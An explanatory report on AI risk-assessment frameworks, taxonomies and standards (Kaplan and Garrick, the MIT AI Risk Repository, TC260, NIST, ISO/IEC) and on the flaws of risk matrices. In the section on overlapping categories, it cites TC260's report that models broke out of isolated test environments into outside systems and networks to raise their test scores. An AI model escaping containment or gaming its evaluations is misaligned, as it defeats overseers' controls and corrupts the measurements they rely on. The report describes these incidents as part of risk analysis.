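# Risk-assessment frameworks for AI systems and causal models of how hazards become harms

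## What do hazard, harm and risk mean in an AI risk assessment?

AI risk assessment means working out how an AI system could cause damage, how probable and how serious that damage would be, and whether it is acceptable. Developers assess their own models before release, lawmakers increasingly require them to, and standards bodies publish procedures for doing so. Most of the vocabulary predates AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the numerical side of it to nuclear and aerospace engineering, particularly a 1975 study for the US nuclear regulator that estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by splitting the failure into smaller events. Other terms come from business management and from research on natural disasters, and these fields use the words differently.

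Risk analysts have long had trouble agreeing on a definition of "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word. The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it.

### The terms, with two examples

The table illustrates the main terms with two examples, crossing an ocean in a rowboat and using an AI system to examine skin lesions for signs of cancer.

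| Term | Meaning | Rowboat | Skin-cancer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The ocean | A system that can misread a lesion |
| Risk source | Anything that can give rise to risk, by itself or together with other things | The rower's inexperience | A doctor's habit of accepting the output unchecked |
| Event | A change in circumstances | A wave swamps the boat | The system labels a cancer harmless and the doctor agrees |
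| Consequence | What the event leads to, good or bad | The rower is in the water | Treatment starts months late |
| Harm | Damage that has actually occurred | The rower drowns | The patient dies of a curable cancer |
| Exposure | The people and things within the hazard's reach | Everyone aboard | Every patient whose lesions the system reads |
| Vulnerability | How susceptible those people and things are | No life jacket | No chance of a second opinion |
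| Likelihood | The chance that something happens | The chance of drowning on one crossing | The chance of a fatal misreading |
| Severity | How bad the harm is | A death, as against a soaking | A death, as against a needless biopsy |

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) separates hazard from risk with the example of crossing an ocean in a rowboat. A passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth faces the same hazard as the rower, but the ship is a safeguard, so the passenger's risk is small. The paper expresses this symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards. Adding safeguards can make the risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero. Simply being aware of a danger also counts as a safeguard.

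Exposure and vulnerability come from disaster research. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) apply them to AI in *AI-Related Risk*, and the skin-cancer system is one of their cases. Its risk comes mainly from the hazard, since a single misdiagnosis can kill. A recommender system, which picks the videos or products that a website displays, does little damage to any one person but reaches nearly everyone online, so its risk comes mainly from exposure. For social robots that keep company with children or frail older people, the main concern is the users' vulnerability. Each component also suggests its own remedy. A regulator can reduce the hazard by keeping a system out of critical uses, a developer can reduce exposure by releasing it to a few users first, and either can reduce vulnerability by giving special protection to the people least able to cope with its errors. Zanotti and colleagues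 acknowledge that some risks may appear only once a system is in use across a whole society, so a small trial would miss them.

Even the meaning of "hazard" varies between fields. In disaster research, a volcanic eruption is a hazard, and the description of a hazard often includes its frequency. Kaplan and Garrick, in a footnote, formally define a hazard as a list of scenarios and their consequences, without their probabilities. Writers on AI risk mostly use the word to mean the source of potential harm, as in the table.

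### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts list three scenarios for the skin-cancer system, at most one of which happens in any year.

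| Scenario | Probability in a year | Patients seriously harmed | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor accepts one misreading of an unusual lesion | 0.2 | 1 | 0.222 |
| The system misses cancers on a skin type rare in its training data | 0.02 | 10 | 0.022 |
| A faulty update hides a common cancer at many hospitals | 0.002 | 100 | 0.002 |

Kaplan and Garrick prefer "probability *and* consequence" to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, which they call misleading because it can give different problems the same value. Here each of the three rows comes to 0.2 patients a year, though hardly any hospital would regard them as the same problem. The combined average of 0.6 patients a year also doesn't show whether the harm comes from frequent small incidents or a rare disaster. The last column keeps this information by adding the probabilities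 from the bottom row upwards. Plotting it against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve.

One feature of the scheme that matters a good deal for AI is the meaning of *p*. Kaplan and Garrick reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and use "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they calibrate with a lottery. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. An analyst can therefore give a probability to something that has never happened. Risk therefore also depends on what the observer knows, so a developer with full access to a model and an outsider without it may reach different figures without either making a mistake.

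A list of scenarios can also be incomplete. Critics of the 1975 reactor study objected that no finite analysis can cover an infinite list of scenarios, and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a residual category, "other", and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Part of that evidence is that nothing in the category has happened so far. They also pointed out that the alternatives to building reactors have unlisted scenarios too. This answer is fair for a technology with a long operating record but weaker for general-purpose AI, where, as Zanotti and colleagues stress, experience is short and people keep finding uses that the designers did not anticipate.

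### Three official definitions of risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is a joint guide to writing safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines risk as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of the harm. Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses nearly the same wording. ISO's general standard, *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be positive, negative or both.

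The choice of definition determines whose losses count. ISO 31000 concerns risk that organisations face. Zanotti and colleagues raise the possibility of a recommender system that exploits its users' weaknesses to sell them more. Measured against the seller's revenue target, the effect is a gain. Under Guide 51 or the AI Act, the assessor has to ask what happens to the users, and the seller's profit is not part of the definition. A company could adopt its users' welfare as one of its objectives, and ISO 31000 would then cover them, but the definition does not require this.

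The European Commission's Joint Research Centre observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the AI Act must address risks to individuals. The draft European standard, listed by Germany's standards institute, DIN, as *AI Risk Management* (2026), therefore excludes the management of risks to organisations. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also prefer Guide 51 for advanced AI, because the danger extends beyond the developer to society. ISO is revising its own standard, *Risk management*, and the third edition had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026.

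Guide 51 and the AI Act differ on what counts as harm. The guide limits harm to people's health, property and the environment. Article 3 of the Act doesn't define harm, but its list of "serious incidents" includes breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a biased system leads a court to jail someone unjustly, and the prisoner comes to no physical harm, an assessor working under the AI Act would have something to record, but one who strictly followed Guide 51 would not.

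Zanotti and colleagues argue that the Act's definition gives too little guidance on reducing risk because it leaves out exposure and vulnerability. This criticism seems right about the Act's text, but it applies less to Guide 51, which breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

### Is a capability a hazard, a risk source or a measure of risk?

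Developers of the most advanced models spend much of their assessment effort testing capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Writers disagree about how to interpret the results.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the capability as the hazard. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Such capabilities count as hazards because they are dual-use: knowledge that helps a medical researcher may also help an attacker, so the capability is a potential source of harm that may never cause any. Jackson and colleagues insist that capabilities are risk sources, not risks. In their view, risk arises when a capability combines with people who want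 to misuse it and targets that are open to attack.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Chin distinguishes hazards from "other risk sources", which makes a hazard one kind of risk source, and concedes that the line between them is partly subjective. Jackson and colleagues describe hazards as "latent model capabilities" later in the same paper, but neither they nor Chin hold that a capability is itself a risk.

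Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of harm and likelihood. The score is therefore not itself an amount of risk, though it is often read that way. Suppose two models get identical scores on a biology test, but one serves a few hundred vetted laboratories and anyone can download the other. The hazard is the same but the risks are very different, and the score doesn't reflect that difference.

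Still, the habit has some merit. A developer can test a capability before release, when there is no harm yet to count. In EU law, Article 3 also ties "systemic risk" to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. But the same definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, so capability alone is not enough.

An assessor who looks for hazards only among capabilities will also overlook systems that do damage by failing at their task, as the skin-cancer system does. A better score would make that system less risky, whereas a better score at designing pathogens means more risk. Chin allows for both kinds of case, competent and incompetent, and designates capabilities as hazards only "where applicable".

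### The stages of an assessment and the instruments that serve them

Risk assessment in ISO 31000 has three stages. Assessors identify risks, analyse how likely and severe they are, and evaluate whether they are acceptable. The next steps are treatment, which means changing the system or its use, and monitoring, which may lead to a new assessment. Guide 51 has much the same sequence, but it counts hazard identification as part of analysis and ranks the treatments: first a safer design, then protective devices, then information for users.

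Evaluating a risk means comparing it with the level considered tolerable. Guide 51 describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers of AI systems to set objective criteria for acceptability but does not fix the level, so two providers could both follow it and accept quite different amounts of risk.

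Assessors use six kinds of instrument for AI risk, and few of them cover every stage of an assessment. A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories, such as criminal misuse or faulty medical advice, without describing how one event leads to the next. It helps with identification, because an assessor can check which entries apply. In a rating procedure, assessors put each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, often on a grid called a risk matrix. The British government does this for threats from pandemics to cyber attacks. Rating helps with rough analysis and with evaluation, because a risk's place on the grid helps assessors decide which risks get attention first.

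A legal duty requires a developer to assess its systems and act on the findings. The duty can cover every stage, including monitoring, but Jackson and colleagues find that current rules, such as the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models, largely do not specify the method of analysis. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or a halt. It links evaluation directly to treatment, usually without an estimate of harm.

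A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It supports risk evaluation, and much of its evidence comes from analysis done elsewhere. A causal pathway model maps the events, conditions and barriers between a hazard and a harm, sometimes as a fault tree or event tree and sometimes with a probability for each step. It mainly supports risk analysis, but it also helps with risk treatment because it shows where a safeguard could stop the hazard from leading to harm.

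## What do lists and taxonomies of AI risks tell an assessor?

An assessor can choose from dozens of ready-made lists of AI risks, but the lists don't match. For example, "privacy" may refer to different things in two lists. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the lists in one public database, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keep up to date.

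### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The team searched academic databases for published classifications of AI risk, using inclusion rules fixed in advance. They then asked the documents' authors to suggest others, and checked the works that the documents cited and the works that cited them. They found 43 documents this way and copied the risks into a spreadsheet with quotations and page numbers. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Version 4 added nine more frameworks and brought the total to more than 1,700 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

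The total is the number of entries, not the number of distinct risks. Unfair discrimination, for example, appears in 63% of the 65 documents, so the database contains many versions of it.

To sort the entries, the team chose the existing classification that fitted them best, tried to place every entry in it, and changed the categories wherever an entry didn't fit. Some source documents sorted risks by broad cause, such as "diffusion of responsibility", and others by specific problem, such as "noisy training data". Neither kind of classification would fit inside the other, so the team ended up with two.

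The domain taxonomy covers the specific problems. It has seven domains, which divide into 24 subdomains. The figures below are for March 2025.

| Domain | One of its subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 4% | 46% |
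| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Competitive dynamics | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness | 26% | 75% |

These shares measure how much authors write about a subject, not how dangerous it is. Misinformation accounts for only 4% of the entries but appears in nearly half of the documents.

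The causal taxonomy sorts the same entries by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the risk), intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal), and timing (whether the risk occurs before or after deployment). Each also has an "other" option for unclear cases. About as many entries attribute the risk to AI (41%) as to humans (39%), and about as many are unintentional (35%) as intentional (34%). Far more involve risks that occur after deployment (62%) than before it (13%).

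### One risk under the causal taxonomy

Suppose a skin-cancer system misses a tumour because its training images included few patients with darker skin, and the doctor accepts the result. An assessor could reasonably classify this risk in three ways, depending on which event they treat as the cause.

| Event | Entity | Intent | Timing | Closest subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train the system on unrepresentative images | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | Unequal performance across groups |
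| The system labels a cancer harmless | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | Lack of capability or robustness |
| The doctor accepts the label unchecked | Human | Unintentional | Post-deployment | Overreliance and unsafe use |

Each row is correct, but the labels don't connect one event with the next. The timing label gives a little order, since training comes before use, but the misreading and the doctor's mistake both count as "post-deployment", as do most entries in the database. Slattery and colleagues also coded each risk as its source presented it, without interpretation, so the labels partly depend on an author's choice of words. "Biased data harms patients" and "doctors trust faulty tools" could describe the same death and get different labels.

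The labels "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" also don't help a hospital decide where to put a safeguard. The options are easy to see once the events are in order. The developer could collect more images before training, the system could flag skin types that were rare in its data, or a second doctor could review each result before the hospital acts on it. The second doctor might catch the error even if the first two measures failed, and might also catch misreadings unrelated to skin colour.

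So the taxonomy's labels give less causal information than the word "causal" in its name suggests. They record a type of cause, which is useful for searching. Slattery and colleagues suggest, for example, using them to separate discrimination risks that start with toxic training data from those that appear when a deployed system shows people toxic content.

### Lists made for other purposes

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a scheme for recording incidents, designed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The scheme requires four elements: a harm, a person or thing that suffers it, an AI system, and a link between the system and the harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as loss of privacy, because organisations agree more readily on what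 counts as tangible harm. It also distinguishes "harm events", which happened, from "harm issues", which nearly happened or reasonably could have. If the doctor in the skin-cancer case overruled the system in time, a coder would record a harm issue.

The required link brings in some causal reasoning, because the system's behaviour must have contributed to the harm, though it need not be the only cause. Discrimination that results from a recruitment tool recommending candidates based on their names meets this requirement. If a child accidentally calls an expensive number on a phone that has an AI assistant, the harm isn't linked to the assistant. The coder has to decide whether there is a link but doesn't have to set out its steps.

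Hoffmann and Frase tried the scheme on about 70 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Consistent coding lets researchers look for patterns across many incidents, and developers can use the results to test for a wider range of weaknesses. Consistency is limited because each organisation first chooses its own definitions of "AI" and "harm".

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, publishes a taxonomy that pairs risks with countermeasures. The first version, in 2024, had two classes of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the second version, in 2025, added a third class and principles for grading risks. The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, appeared in September 2026. Its "inherent" risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. "Application" risks arise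 in use and include those from robots, cyberattacks and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. "Secondary" risks are wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including a possible loss of human control.

Each class has its own section of safeguards. A risk's grade depends on the system's intelligence, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. The framework is voluntary, but regulators may treat it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

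Some of TC260's entries contain parts of a causal account. In one passage, TC260 warns that a model's abnormal reasoning can turn directly into real cyberattacks when limits on the model's behaviour, isolation from other systems, and live monitoring are too weak. The passage identifies barriers between a hazard and a harm, which most lists do not. An assessor would still need to know in what order the barriers act, how likely each is to fail, and whether one failure makes the others more likely.

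The framework also reflects national concerns. For example, it lists the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This risk does not fit naturally into any of the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 has the simplest scheme. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) describes it as the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use and include effects on jobs. These groups suit a report for governments because criminals, faulty products and upheaval in the labour market call for different policies. But a single case can fall into more than one group, as when a criminal exploits a malfunction.

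### Experts' ratings of the 24 risks

A list doesn't show which of its entries matter most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports how 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes judged the importance of the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see how the rest of the panel answered, and can then revise their answers.

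For each risk, the experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, across ten areas of harm such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy. They did this for two scenarios covering 2025 to 2030. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific protections. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

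Under business as usual, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the most severe expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the estimates, but all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

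The experts also rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. Of 14 economic sectors, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. "Vulnerability" here includes exposure, which Zanotti and colleagues treat as a separate component of risk, so a high rating may mean that a sector uses a lot of AI, that it would suffer badly from a failure, or both.

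The initiative points out that most established approaches to risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is serious if the estimates are roughly right, but they are averages, which a minority of very high answers can pull up. The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. A single severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, but most people would not consider that as bad as a million deaths. And the estimates are for whole categories, so they don't show what chain of events each expert had in mind.

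### Overlapping categories and double counting

An assessor cannot combine the panel's estimates into one probability of an AI catastrophe from the taxonomy alone, because it does not specify how the risks overlap or depend on one another. If each of the 18 risks had a probability of exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the 18 were different descriptions of the same catastrophe, the chance would be 10%.

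The categories in the MIT taxonomy overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers models that could cause mass harm through weapons development or cyberattacks, including in the hands of malicious people. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers people using AI for those purposes. The first is mostly a hazard, and the second is mostly an event that the hazard makes possible. "Competitive dynamics" can come before both, because developers racing each other are more likely to release unsafe systems. One disaster could involve all three if a company rushed its testing to beat a rival and released a model that was very good at hacking, and an attacker then used the model to shut down a power grid. All three risks are among the panel's top five, and an assessor who treated them as separate dangers would count that disaster three times.

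TC260's framework has a similar overlap. Under model safety, it reports that models have broken out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. Under threats to cybersecurity, it again describes advanced models escaping a test environment and connecting to outside networks. Listing the behaviour twice helps readers who look up different headings, but anyone counting the entries has to remove the duplicate.

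Overlap between categories does no harm when an assessor uses a taxonomy as a checklist, since a risk that appears twice is harder to miss. It becomes a problem when someone counts entries, adds probabilities or divides a safety budget between the categories.

### The case for starting with a list

Defenders of taxonomies can fairly reply to these criticisms that nobody can trace a path from a hazard they haven't thought of, so a pathway model needs a list of hazards to start from. Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, which traces such paths, begins with its own taxonomy of hazards. Steimers and Schneider intended their list, one of the Repository's source documents, for similar use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the list comes with a process for including sources of risk in the assessment of a particular system.

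Combining lists also improves coverage. The documents in the Repository mention 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the most complete mentions only 19, so an assessor who relied on any one of them would miss several kinds of risk. The Repository's categories also provide a shared vocabulary. Researchers have used them, along with several related taxonomies, to classify more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). An online tool described in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side, so a regulator can look for problems that cause incidents but that few rules address.

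However, the Repository collects only risks that someone has already put in a published classification, and new technology can create risks that those classifications don't include. As of March 2025, only 5% of its source documents mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. An assessor would still need Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios, however long the list became.

A list of risks can also include things that are not hazards. Slattery and colleagues describe their domain taxonomy as a mixture of hazards and harms, and some entries, such as governance failure, are background conditions that make other risks worse. Before building a pathway model, an assessor has to decide which entries are starting points, which are events along the way and which are the final harms. After drafting the model, the assessor can use the list again to check for gaps. For example,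 an assessor who had traced the skin-cancer case only as far as the missed tumour could go back through the 24 subdomains, find "loss of privacy", and ask what happens to the patients' photographs.

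## How do general standards have organisations rate AI risks?

Once an organisation has listed its risks, it has to decide which to deal with first. General standards describe how to organise this work for almost any AI system, from a hospital's diagnostic software to a bank's chatbot. The best known in the United States is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO and IEC publish the main international ones. These standards specify in some detail who should assess risks, when, and what they should write down, but they let assessors choose how to estimate each risk. Many organisations use a risk matrix.

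### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve. The table shows the main products of each function, with invented entries for a hospital that wants to use the skin-cancer system.

| Function | What the organisation produces | What the hospital might write |
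|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, named responsibilities, an inventory of AI systems and plans for retiring them | The medical director decides whether doctors may use the system |
| Map | The intended use, the users, the risk tolerance, and the likelihood and size of each impact | Doctors will use it on adults with a suspicious lesion, and a misreading could delay treatment |
| Measure | Test results, details of the tests and a record of the risks that nobody can measure | It misses 4% of cancers on light skin and 11% on dark skin |
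| Manage | A decision on whether to go ahead, a ranking of the risks, a response to each and a record of the risk that remains | A second doctor checks every result for patients with dark skin |

NIST expects most organisations to set up governance and then start with mapping, but they can take the functions in any order and should repeat them as the system and its uses change. Mapping should give the hospital enough information to make an initial decision on whether to adopt the system. For measurement, NIST wants regular reviews to involve people who did not build the system. The possible responses to a risk include reducing it, transferring it (to an insurer, for example), avoiding it and accepting it. The hospital also needs a way to switch the system off if it does not perform as intended.

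Only one of the 72 outcomes, Map 5.1, calls for an estimate of how likely and how large each impact is. In its Playbook, a companion set of suggestions, NIST mentions red-amber-green scales, simulations and econometric methods as ways to rate impacts, and advises organisations to apply their chosen scale in the same way to all their AI systems. One hospital could therefore rate an impact "amber" while another estimates "two to five late diagnoses a year", and both would have followed the framework. None of the outcomes calls for an account of the events that lead from a misreading to a late diagnosis.

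NIST left the method open because, as its *Framing Risk* (2023) explains, experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, laboratory results can differ from those in real use, and a developer may not tell its customers how it measured a risk. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that it is high or low. The framework sets no level of acceptable risk, but it does contain one firm instruction, that an organisation should safely stop developing and using a system that presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until it can manage them. Each organisation chooses its own risk tolerance and method of estimation, so it has a lot of say over when that instruction applies.

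In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including confident false statements and easier access to information about weapons, and lists more than 200 suggested actions. myctrl.tools' *Measure 1* reproduces some of these actions, including tracing where digital content came from and comparing test results between demographic groups. The actions give an assessor more evidence about a generative system than the general framework would, but the assessor still has to decide how to turn that evidence into a rating.

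NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them could affect outcomes such as Govern 3, on diverse teams, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, but would not add a prescribed method. NIST had not published the revised version by early December 2026. In April it released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

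The name of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may change. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated the next day, has the new term in its title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

### The ISO/IEC standards

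ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies the stages of ISO 31000 to AI. To help organisations identify risks, its annexes list sources such as poor transparency, a high level of automation and problems with training data. The standard is guidance, so an organisation cannot pass or fail it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. They cover the organisation's AI "management system", meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews it uses to control its AI work. The organisation must document a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks, and a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. It must also assess how each system could affect individuals and society.

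ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps heavily with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST matched its framework's outcomes to clauses in the final draft of 42001 and found counterparts for, among others, deciding how much risk management a system needs and reviewing the process periodically. A hospital that has done the work for one would already have much of the paperwork for the other.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, repeated risk assessments should give consistent, valid and comparable results. This is hard to achieve, and the standard prescribes no method for doing it. A certificate is much stronger evidence that an organisation runs the required kind of process than that its risk estimates are right or that any particular system is safe.

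ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. The assessor describes the system, its data and where it will be used, identifies everyone it could affect, and records the foreseeable benefits and harms along with measures to deal with them. For the skin-cancer system, those affected would include patients who never use the software and may not know that their doctor does. The standard partly makes up for ISO 31000's focus on an organisation's own objectives.

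IEC 31010, the companion to ISO 31000, describes dozens of risk-assessment techniques. They include fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and other causal techniques, as well as the risk matrix. All are optional, so an organisation can rate its risks on a matrix without tracing how each hazard leads to harm.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) started from the 2019 edition of this catalogue to find techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They strongly recommend risk matrices, taxonomies and the Delphi method. They also recommend causal mapping, in which experts draw the causes and consequences of an event, but less strongly. They left out fault trees and event trees, which they think may be too simple by themselves for catastrophes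 with political and economic causes as well as technical ones.

Koessler and Schuett use the matrix more carefully than the general standards require, though. They put it at the end of the process, to evaluate risks that assessors have already analysed by other means, and they advise companies not to rely on any single technique.

### How a risk matrix works

To build a risk matrix, an organisation divides likelihood and severity into bands and gives each combination of bands, or cell, a rating. An assessor estimates how likely and how severe a risk is, then looks up the rating in the matching cell. The rating determines what the organisation does next. For example, it might require a director's approval before a project with a "high" risk continues, but only a yearly review for a "low" one.

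Here is a small matrix for yearly financial losses.

| Likelihood in a year | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1–10 million | Loss over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10–50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose the hospital's assessor has two risks to rate. Risk A is a faulty update that leads to many late diagnoses, with a probability of 9% and a loss of $9 million. Risk B is a leak of patients' photographs, with a probability of 11% and a loss of $1.1 million. Multiplying probability by loss gives the expected loss:

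- Risk A: 0.09 × $9,000,000 = $810,000
- Risk B: 0.11 × $1,100,000 = $121,000

Both losses are in the $1–10 million column, but their probabilities fall on opposite sides of the 10% line. The matrix therefore rates B "medium" and A "low", although A's expected loss is 6.7 times as large. If the hospital can afford to deal with only one of them this year and follows the matrix, it will spend the money on B, the smaller risk.

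The case for dealing with A first also holds if we compare the full probabilities and losses instead of the expected losses. A defender of the matrix might ask for this comparison, since Kaplan and Garrick objected to ranking risks by expected loss. The chance of losing at least $1 million is nearly the same for both risks, at 9% for A and 11% for B, but only A can cost the hospital $9 million. Putting B first would require giving a lot of weight to a difference of two percentage points.

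Moving the line to 8% would give A and B the same rating, but other pairs would then be ranked wrongly, because the cells cover overlapping ranges of expected loss. With the line at 10%, a risk in the "medium" cell of the middle column can have an expected loss of $100,000 to $5 million, while one in the "low" cell below it can have an expected loss of almost $1 million. If two risks both have expected losses between $100,000 and $1 million, the smaller one can therefore get the higher rating.

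The problem is worse when the more likely risks are less damaging. Suppose four risks have probabilities of 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%, and losses of $9 million, $7 million, $2 million and $1.5 million. Their expected losses are $720,000, $630,000, $220,000 and $180,000. The matrix rates the first two "low" and the last two "medium", so it gets all four comparisons between a "low" and a "medium" risk wrong, whereas random guessing would get two right on average.

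"What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", by the risk analyst Tony Cox, works out these defects mathematically. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices for some purposes, lists Cox's findings among their limitations. Matrices can give the same rating to very different risks, can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than 10% in his example quoted in eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009).

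That last figure is for random pairs of risks, and an organisation's actual risks may be easier to tell apart. If one risk is a thousand times larger than another, even a crude grid will often rank them correctly. However, a negative correlation between likelihood and severity is a realistic worry for AI. A chatbot makes small mistakes every day, while the disasters that concern safety researchers are rare or have never happened.

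The right-hand column also handles such disasters poorly because it has no upper limit. A lawsuit that costs $20 million and a pandemic that kills millions of people both cause losses over $10 million, so they fall in the same column. If each has a probability under 10%, both are rated "medium". The organisation could add columns for larger losses, but the last one would still have no upper limit unless the organisation set one.

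A matrix can also misrepresent how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose a second doctor's review cuts the probability of a $5 million loss from 40% to 20%. The expected loss falls by half, but the rating stays "medium". A minor improvement that cuts the probability from 11% to 9% changes the rating to "low", although it reduces the expected loss by less than a fifth. A manager who wants better ratings at the lowest cost would choose the minor improvement.

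### How consistently do people score risks?

The assessor's estimates can also be wrong, since most of them are somebody's judgement. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that people tend to underestimate risks, especially when a high rating would delay a launch or require expensive controls. An early guess can also anchor later ones, and assessors may give too much weight to incidents they remember well. With the matrix above, a team under pressure could turn a "medium" into a "low" by changing 11% to 9%, and a reviewer would have trouble proving that the lower figure was wrong.

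Murphy and Matthews base this argument on general research into judgement and organisations. They did not measure how much assessors agree about the same AI system. They cite failures such as Zillow's home-pricing algorithm, which led to $304 million in losses, but do not report how the company had rated the risk beforehand, so it is unclear whether subjective scoring was to blame.

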